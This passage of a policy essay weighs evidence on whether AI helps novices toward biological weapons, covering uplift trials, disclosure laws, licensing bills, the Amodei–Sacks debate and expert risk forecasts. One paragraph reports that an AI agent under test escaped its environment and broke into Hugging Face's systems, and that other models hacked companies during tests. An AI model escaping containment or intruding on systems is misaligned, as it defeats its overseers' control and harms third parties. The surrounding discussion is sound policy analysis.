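An attacker needs more than good written answers. They also need the practical skill that Aum Shinrikyo's biological programme lacked. To test whether AI can supply that skill, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, put 153 beginners in a laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Using a harmless virus, the volunteers had to teach themselves five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. They received training only in safety and the use of AI. Seventy-seven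 of them could use the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off.

Only four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) finished the three central tasks. If two more people with AI had finished, that group would have had the higher completion rate, so the comparison is very weak evidence about whether AI helped.

Far fewer people succeeded than the researchers had expected. Given the low success rate, they then calculated that a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. If AI had raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would probably have missed it.

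The rest of the data suggests a modest benefit. Among people with AI, 69% succeeded at growing human cells, against 55% of those without it, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Among those who attended nearly every session, the rates were 80% and 63%, a significant difference. People with AI also got further through the work at 21 of the 22 stages tracked. Pooling all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a slight hindrance) to 2.62.

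Both groups of volunteers named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the weeks, those with AI became less convinced that it was helping, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

| Study | Volunteers | Stand-in task | Result | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | About a dozen teams | Planning an attack on paper | No clear difference | Very few teams |
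| OpenAI, 2024 | 100 | Written questions | Up to 0.88 points higher out of 10 with AI | Could be luck |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Groups of about 8 to 10 | Written plans | 63% with AI, 25% without | 13 points either way |
| Written biology problems, 2026 | 57 | Eight sets of problems | 4.16 times as accurate with AI | 2.63 to 6.87 times |
| Laboratory trial, 2026 | 153 | Laboratory work | 5.2% finished with AI, 6.6% without | 0.24 to 2.62 times as likely |

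The last two studies are compatible, because AI can greatly improve a beginner's written answers while doing little to improve his laboratory work, at least within eight weeks. The laboratory study tested something closer to what an attacker would have to do, so it deserves more weight than the written tests. But it used models from mid-2025, and the companies have since replaced them with much stronger ones. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their figure as an estimate of the worst case.

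### Determined attackers and rare talents

The laboratory trial made some things easier for the volunteers than they would be for an attacker. They didn't have to buy equipment or materials from a supplier who might become suspicious, as one did with Larry Wayne Harris. They also practised separate tasks without having to combine them into one project, and they had no reason to hide from the police.

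In other respects the trial was harder than real life. An attacker can work for years, as Aum Shinrikyo did, recruit people with laboratory experience, and learn to use AI much better than someone with four hours of training. He may also be far more motivated than a student paid by the hour. No ethical experiment can recruit people who want to commit mass murder, so nobody knows whether they would benefit more or less from AI than the volunteers did.

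A trial is also bad at finding rare talent. Suppose AI gives one beginner in 1,000 an ability that he could not have gained otherwise. The chance that a group of 77 includes even one such person is

1 − 0.999⁷⁷

or about 7%, so the trial would almost certainly find nothing. Yet among 10 million users there would be 10,000 of these people. If each had the 1 in 10 million yearly chance of attacking that the earlier examples assumed, they would add about 1 in 1,000 to the yearly chance of an attempt.

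A sceptic could fairly answer that far more than 10,000 people already have such training and hardly ever attack anyone. But most trained biologists have spent years among colleagues who might notice something wrong, unlike a person who learns alone from a chatbot. The trials can't settle this disagreement because they measure people's abilities but not their intentions.

### Laws that require disclosure

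California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, according to *United States*, a summary by Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie. The frameworks must cover catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model will give expert-level help with biological or chemical weapons. The state can fine a company for breaking its own published framework, but can't stop it from releasing a model.

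The law therefore uses uplift trials only indirectly. A developer has to explain how it assesses the danger, but it chooses the test and decides how much uplift is too much. One company could rely on written problems, where AI helps a great deal, and another on laboratory work, where it has so far helped only a little. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic wrote a framework to satisfy SB 53 alongside the policy it already had. He worries that a less scrupulous company could give the state a document that has little to do with its behavior.

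New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and imposes similar duties. The legislature's original version would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final version dropped this ban.

The European Union's AI Act goes further. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must test them, reduce any risk of large-scale harm and report serious incidents. They don't need approval before a release, but the European Commission can fine them and order them to restrict or withdraw a dangerous model. Withdrawal works for a model that runs on the company's own computers, but people who have already downloaded a model can keep using it.

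These laws bind developers who intend no harm, and leave existing criminal law to punish people who misuse models. They are therefore advance controls, but light ones. A company can obey SB 53 by writing down its practices and following them, which is much less of a burden than applying for a licence. Perault's argument for regulating only the use of AI would still rule out such a law.

### Bills that would let officials block a release

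By early December 2026, members of Congress had proposed three major bills on the most capable AI models. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, explain that all three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a testing system for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The bills differ in how much government approval a model would need in advance.

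The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. As introduced in July, it would make developers publish information about their models, plan for severe risks, report incidents and submit to outside review, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). It sets no binding federal safety standards. The July version would also have overridden state laws such as California's, but in November its Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, proposed keeping any state law that protects people better, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports.

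Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is a licensing law that would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent organisations would do the testing. The SAFE AI Act would instead put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before anyone used them, including the company's own staff. Its sponsors, two Democrats and a Republican, announced it in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). The bill would also make developers liable when their models cause unintended harm to outsiders, and would let officials limit how fast a company's models improve. Most of it would take effect after 18 months, though the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately.

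| Law or bill | Status in December 2026 | What developers must do | Can officials block a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | In force | Publish a safety framework, report incidents | No |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Starts January 2027 | Much the same | No |
| AI Act (European Union) | In force | Test models, reduce risks, report incidents | Yes, but without approving each release |
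| FRONTIER Act | Bill | Publish plans, report incidents, accept outside review | Yes |
| MONITOR Act | Bill | Pass outside tests and get approval | Yes, every release needs approval |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Meet federal standards, admit government evaluators | Yes, including use inside the company |

These bills gained their urgency from computer break-ins by AI systems, which had little to do with biology. In July 2026 an AI agent that OpenAI was testing escaped from its test environment and broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI software. Anthropic then disclosed that its own models had hacked three companies during tests. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) lists several bills that members of Congress introduced amid this news.

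The proposed AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow down or shut off a powerful system, with fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the break-in. Broadband Breakfast points out that the bill covers only systems that a company offers to others, and excludes incidents during structured testing. The break-in began during a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released, so the bill might not have applied to it.

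An incident like this is good evidence that companies can lose control of their models, and legislators can take it seriously without a laboratory trial. But it isn't evidence about whether a chatbot helps a terrorist to grow a virus. A regulator who had to approve models under the MONITOR Act would still need to answer that question for each one, using either a quick written test that may exaggerate the danger or a slow laboratory trial. Hong and colleagues finished their laboratory work with 153 volunteers in August 2025 and published in February 2026. Two of the companies released new models before the laboratory work ended.

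The government has already restricted models without any of these bills. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, and the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit a release. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, note that both restrictions ended within weeks after informal negotiations. They cite two legal scholars who consider such improvised regulation less transparent, accountable and stable than a statute. This weakens the case for leaving the law unchanged, because without a licensing law officials would probably still restrict models, using whatever powers they already have.

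A narrower control would restrict the data used to train specialised biological models, without restricting chatbots. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes five levels of control, with no restrictions on the vast majority of biological data. It reports that two models whose developers excluded certain virus data did noticeably worse on tasks involving viruses. Dangerous new data could therefore be a bottleneck, like the companies that make DNA to order. But the restriction would not cover data that is already public, and the paper accepts that models might learn to do without the restricted data.

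### Amodei, Sacks and "regulatory capture"

Dario Amodei, the best-known advocate of a power to block releases, is chief executive of Anthropic, which the power would bind. In June 2026 he wrote that disclosure laws were no longer enough and that the government should block or reverse unsafe releases, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) contrasts his proposal with a plan OpenAI had published eight days earlier, under which an outside evaluator could not stop a release.

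In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued in September that companies should slow down so that safety work could keep up, and he listed bioterrorism among the dangers. Later that month the leading companies signed an accord with President Trump. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) describes the accord as voluntary and reports that Trump has encouraged the industry to police itself.

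In November Amodei set out what a law should contain. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* summarises his five principles:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they start to train a new frontier model or use one internally, and would report serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed testers would examine models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, national security and loss of control, and regulators could block training, internal use or release.
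- Outside evaluators would work inside each company with access similar to an employee's.
- A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop the next one, except for safety work.
- Regulators could stop models that passed certain levels of ability without matching improvements in safety.

The law would apply only to companies at the frontier, and states could set stricter rules. Amodei did not specify any levels of ability, so the regulator would have to set them, which is the hardest decision.

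David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council of advisers on science and technology, called the plan "regulatory capture", a term for an industry shaping regulation to serve itself, often by keeping competitors out. He argued that testing and auditing are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but would be unworkable for the many small models that businesses adapt to their own needs (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*).

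Perault made a similar argument, and both are right that fixed costs burden small companies most. But Amodei would exempt those companies. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic's June plan covered only developers with more than $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending, and only models above a certain size.

The exemption answers most of Sacks's complaint but creates another problem. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models that anyone can download and alter until few safeguards are left. A terrorist would probably prefer such a model. A law could cover small developers only when a test shows that their model gives dangerous help with weapons, but a small company might not be able to afford the test.

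Anthropic's lobbying also gives people reason to be suspicious, though it doesn't quite fit Sacks's account. In October, Politico published a draft bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make a dangerous model harder to block than it is now. A company trying to burden its rivals with regulation would probably not have proposed a weaker bill, so the draft looks more like an ordinary attempt to get rules the company could accept.

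Sacks also asked why the companies need a law. In a September reply to Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman, reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026), he told them to "go ahead" and slow down by themselves. He argued that they already have good reason to be careful, because customers avoid unpredictable models and a serious cyberattack could expose the companies to enormous product-liability claims.

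This argument is persuasive for cyberattacks, which often hurt the companies' own customers, but much weaker for biological weapons, whose victims may never have bought anything from an AI company. Even the largest developer might not be able to pay for all the damage, and the victims' families could lose in court, as families did in the Istanbul nightclub case. Amodei wants to keep liability and add regulation. Shavell's model also supports this combination when the injurer could pay for only part of the harm.

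*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes voluntary steps Anthropic has taken, including delaying work on its next model by at least six weeks. But one company's delay doesn't bind the others, and an attacker can use whichever model has the weakest safeguards.

Sacks also compared an approval system to the offices where American drivers queue for their licences, and predicted that China would win while American models waited, according to *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), published by the partisan website Freedom Bunker. He expects officials to use approval to censor what models say, according to the same website's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats' Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026).

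Legislators can reduce the danger of censorship by letting officials refuse a model only for a short list of catastrophic risks, and by giving companies a quick appeal to a court. Delays in approval are harder to avoid, because an eight-week laboratory trial for every new model would seriously slow an industry that releases several a year. A regulator without time for a trial would have to rely on written tests. As a compromise, the regulator could allow a model's release under restrictions, such as strict filters on biological questions, and relax them if a laboratory trial found that the model gave attackers little extra help.

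Other critics think Amodei has asked for too little. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently. Amodei opposes a general pause because he thinks authoritarian states might then get ahead and he expects great benefits from AI, especially in medicine. The Casar and Sanders bill is a response to loss of control rather than misuse. A model far short of superintelligence could still give dangerous help with a virus, so even a successful ban would not resolve the question of misuse.

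Sacks accepted in May 2025 that some worries about AI were legitimate, but said companies were exaggerating them beyond any evidence. The laboratory trial partly supports him, since it found no significant increase in the number of beginners who finished the work. The written tests and the steady improvement of the models support Amodei. Lawfare quotes Amodei as writing that the search for evidence of danger must be honest enough to "turn up evidence of a lack of danger". To meet that standard, a law would have to state before each trial which results would loosen the restrictions and which would tighten them, and fund trials large enough to tell the two apart. None of the three bills is known to do this.

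## Expert estimates of the danger

A licensing rule can be worth its cost if the yearly chance of an attack is 1 in 10,000 but not if it is 1 in 10 million. Neither past attacks nor uplift trials show which figure is closer, so the remaining option is to ask people who study such dangers for their best guess. Researchers have done so several times since 2008, though much less often about nanotechnology than about biology and AI.

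### The 2008 survey

In July 2008 the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford held a conference on global catastrophic risks. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, report how participants answered an informal survey about the chance of various disasters before 2100. These are some of the median answers:

| Cause of death | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
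|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| The worst nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| The worst engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% |

The participants thought nanotechnology weapons were five to ten times as likely as a nanotechnology accident to cause each level of harm, which fits Drexler's view that abuse is the greater danger. They also thought these weapons were as likely as AI to cause human extinction.

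The survey is now mainly of historical interest. Sandberg and Bostrom did not report how many people answered, and advised readers to treat the results with caution. They left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero, so the medians could be too high. People who attend a conference on catastrophes are also likely to be more worried than most. According to Reason's *The End of Humanity*, the speakers included Treder and Phoenix, who expected molecular manufacturing within a couple of decades. Participants who shared that expectation would have thought an attack possible for most of the century.

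Another speaker at the conference cited an expert who gave a 50% chance of a nuclear terrorist attack within ten years, and no such attack happened. This is a reason not to treat an alarming estimate as knowledge, though it doesn't prove the expert wrong, since events given a 50% chance should fail to happen about half the time.

The question about weapons also covered wars between states, so the 25% is not an estimate of the chance that a private attacker will kill a million people. Spread evenly over 92 years, the 25% comes to about 0.3% a year, but the actual danger is zero until somebody builds a fabricator.

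Later estimates for nanotechnology are scarce. *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* (2023) describes a series of questions on the forecasting website Metaculus that has included nanotechnology since 2018. The series counts only disasters that kill at least 10% of humanity, or about 800 million people. In *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the writer gives nanotechnology a 0.5% chance of causing an existential catastrophe by 2100, but calls this estimate poorly thought out. It is a tenth of the 2008 median for extinction.

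### Experts against superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a more careful exercise in 2022. Over four months, 80 experts and 89 superforecasters (people who had excelled in earlier forecasting contests) estimated the chances of various disasters and tried to persuade each other, with money for those who succeeded. The institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster 1%. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that neither group changed the other's views much.

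Fourteen of the experts specialised in biological risks. Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, compares their estimates for a genetically engineered pathogen with those of the superforecasters:

| Outcome by 2100 | Median biorisk expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Kills more than 1% of humanity within five years | 10.25% | 4% |
| Kills at least 10% of humanity within five years | 3% | 0.8% |
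| Leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | 1% | 0.01% |

The experts' figure is less than three times the other group's in the first row and a hundred times the other group's in the last. The two groups disagreed most about the disasters least like anything that has happened. The last two rows come from the final survey, which only seven biorisk experts completed, so replacing one or two of them could have changed the result noticeably.

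The forecasters also estimated how often private individuals and groups would use biological weapons. By 2050, superforecasters expected one attack that killed more than 1,000 people and 0.038 attacks that killed more than 100,000, the latter a chance of roughly 1 in 700 a year. The experts expected two of the smaller attacks and no larger attacks by either private attackers or states. Yet they gave a higher probability than the superforecasters did to a pathogen killing 80 million people. Accidental releases could explain part of this inconsistency. Williams suggests that some forecasters may not have connected their overall estimates with their estimates of how a disaster would happen.

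*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) converts the estimates in the table's first row into yearly rates. The experts' rate is 0.18% a year until 2030, rises to 0.35% between 2030 and 2050, and then falls to 0.05%. The superforecasters' rate stays between 0.04% and 0.06%. If the experts are right, the strictest controls may be needed for only a few decades, which favours laws that expire unless legislators renew them.

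### What safeguards might achieve

The size of the danger matters less to the dispute over advance controls than how far the controls would reduce it. For *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 biology and biosecurity experts and 22 superforecasters to estimate the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how AI and safeguards would change that chance.

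| Situation | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| No particular assumption about AI | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problems | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI and on DNA orders | 0.4% |

The safeguards cut the estimated risk by about two-thirds, almost to its original level. Superforecasters gave similar answers about AI's effect on the risk, unlike in the 2022 tournament. This is perhaps because the question concerned a smaller disaster only three years away.

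This is the most direct support that any survey gives to advance controls, but it rests on opinion. Nobody measured the effect of the safeguards, and there is still no publicly known case of DNA screening preventing an attack. The safeguards were also quite restrictive. Governments would have made DNA companies check customers and orders, and required the most capable AI models to be proprietary so that nobody could download one and remove its protections. The institute's summary doesn't give a figure for better policing, so a defender of intent-based law could fairly say that the forecasters never compared the two remedies.

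Most of the experts thought AI would not match the virologists until after 2030, but an OpenAI model had done so by April 2025. Taken literally, the experts' answers then implied a risk of 1.5% instead of 0.3%.

Forecasters made the opposite mistake in a later survey. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 forecasters what share of beginners with AI would finish the central tasks in the laboratory trial. The median prediction was 27%, but the result was 5.2%. Virologists were the least accurate, at 40%, and superforecasters the most accurate, at 16%. Forecasters had thus underestimated AI on written problems and overestimated its help in the laboratory, so a legislator can't correct their estimates by always adjusting them in the same direction.

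The trial's results barely affected views of the wider danger. Of the 65 forecasters who answered again, 26 lowered their estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. If a future trial found that AI made beginners five times as likely to succeed, the forecasters' median estimate would rise only to 0.7%. They evidently thought that laboratory skill was one of several obstacles.

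### How reliable are the numbers?

Individual estimates varied widely around the medians. In the first round of Parry and colleagues' survey, a quarter of the forecasters put the chance of an outbreak at 0.005% or less, and another quarter put it at 1% or more, which is at least 200 times as high.

Recruitment probably affected the results too. The Forecasting Research Institute told a reader of Williams's post that its biorisk experts were likely to be more worried than people at an ordinary health security conference, because it had recruited some of them through groups that work on existential risk. About 42% of all the experts in the tournament had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, in which such risks are a common concern, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Readers discussing the tournament online also noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with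 19% of the superforecasters.

Wording can matter even more. When the institute asked members of the public for a percentage, the median chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5%. When it later showed people from the same sample some examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, and asked them to complete the phrase "1 in X", the median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. An employee of the institute expected experts and superforecasters to be less easily swayed, which is plausible, since they are more used to thinking about probabilities. But even an effect a thousand times smaller would change their estimates by a factor of 750.

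Of the tournament's 172 questions, 38 now have answers. On those, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and individuals in both groups did no better than a rule that nothing would change. That rule did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen. It would also have done well on terrorism in the United States every year until 2001, when it would have missed the September 11 attacks. People who had been accurate so far were no more or less worried about the long run than the others, so accuracy so far is not a reason to believe one group over the other.

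A longer record would not help much in choosing between forecasts, because even thirty years without a catastrophe would be only slight evidence for an annual risk of 0.03% over one of 0.3%.

*An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2024) examines the methods behind 67 estimates of dangers to humanity's survival. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe*, a reply to an earlier version of that work, points out that the worst catastrophes have never happened, so nobody can calculate their probability from past cases. A forecaster estimating the chance of a fabricator attack has to choose which past events resemble it, and will get a different answer by choosing terrorist attacks with germs than by choosing computer viruses. AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities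 are too unreliable to inform policy* makes this argument about AI and concludes that governments should not rely on such numbers.

That conclusion is right about any policy that depends on a precise figure. But a government that refuses to use estimates still has to decide whether to require a licence, so it is better to ask how wrong the estimate could be without changing the decision.

### Decisions that survive a tenfold error

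If a human-caused epidemic would kill 100,000 people and a life is worth $10 million, the 0.3% yearly chance of one amounts to an expected loss of $3 billion a year. The table shows what share of the danger each of three policies would have to remove to be worth its cost if the true chance were ten times lower or higher. The costs of the first two policies are invented. The third is universal surveillance, which Bostrom estimates would cost $140 per person.

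| Policy and yearly cost | If the chance is 0.03% | If it is 0.3% | If it is 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light screening, $50 million | 17% | 1.7% | 0.17% |
| Heavy licensing, $1 billion | Impossible | 33% | 3.3% |
| Universal surveillance, $1.1 trillion | Impossible | Impossible | Impossible |

The case for light screening holds even if the median estimate of the danger is ten times too high or too low, provided the screening works reasonably well. The case for heavy licensing doesn't hold across that range, so its supporters need better evidence than a survey. But a quarter of the forecasters put the danger at 0.005% or less, and at 0.005% light screening would have to prevent every such epidemic just to break even. It would also cost more than it saved if the danger were ten times smaller than the median estimate and safeguards removed only 7% of it instead of two-thirds.

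Surveillance looks hopeless here partly because the example assumes only 100,000 deaths. If the chance were 3% and an epidemic killed 4 million people, a system that prevented every death would be worth its price. The stronger objection to surveillance is that the government running it may become authoritarian. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a Forecasting Research Institute survey from May and June 2026, found that the median expert gave a roughly 25% chance that two of today's eight largest democracies would become authoritarian by 2040 if AI advanced rapidly. Even if that figure is ten times too high, a government should hesitate to build a system that watches everyone.

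Some policy comparisons don't depend on the probability of an attack. In the earlier example, a research ban that prevented people from building defences led to nearly twice as many expected deaths as a licence. If an attack is ten times less likely than assumed, both totals fall to a tenth and the licence is still better, as long as the defences would work.

A tenfold error in the estimated danger of nanotechnology weapons makes no difference to whether a government should start licensing household fabricators now, because there are none to license. Requiring laboratories to report milestones is cheap enough to be justified despite such an error. If the 2008 median for a million deaths is ten times too high, the chance is 2.5% and the expected toll by 2100 is 25,000 lives, or $250 billion. Reporting that cost $1 million a year for the rest of the century would have to reduce that danger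 by only about 1 part in 3,000 to justify its cost. If nine-tenths of the danger came from states that ignored the rule, reporting would have to reduce the remainder by about 1 part in 300. If molecular manufacturing proves impossible, the government will have wasted $1 million a year.
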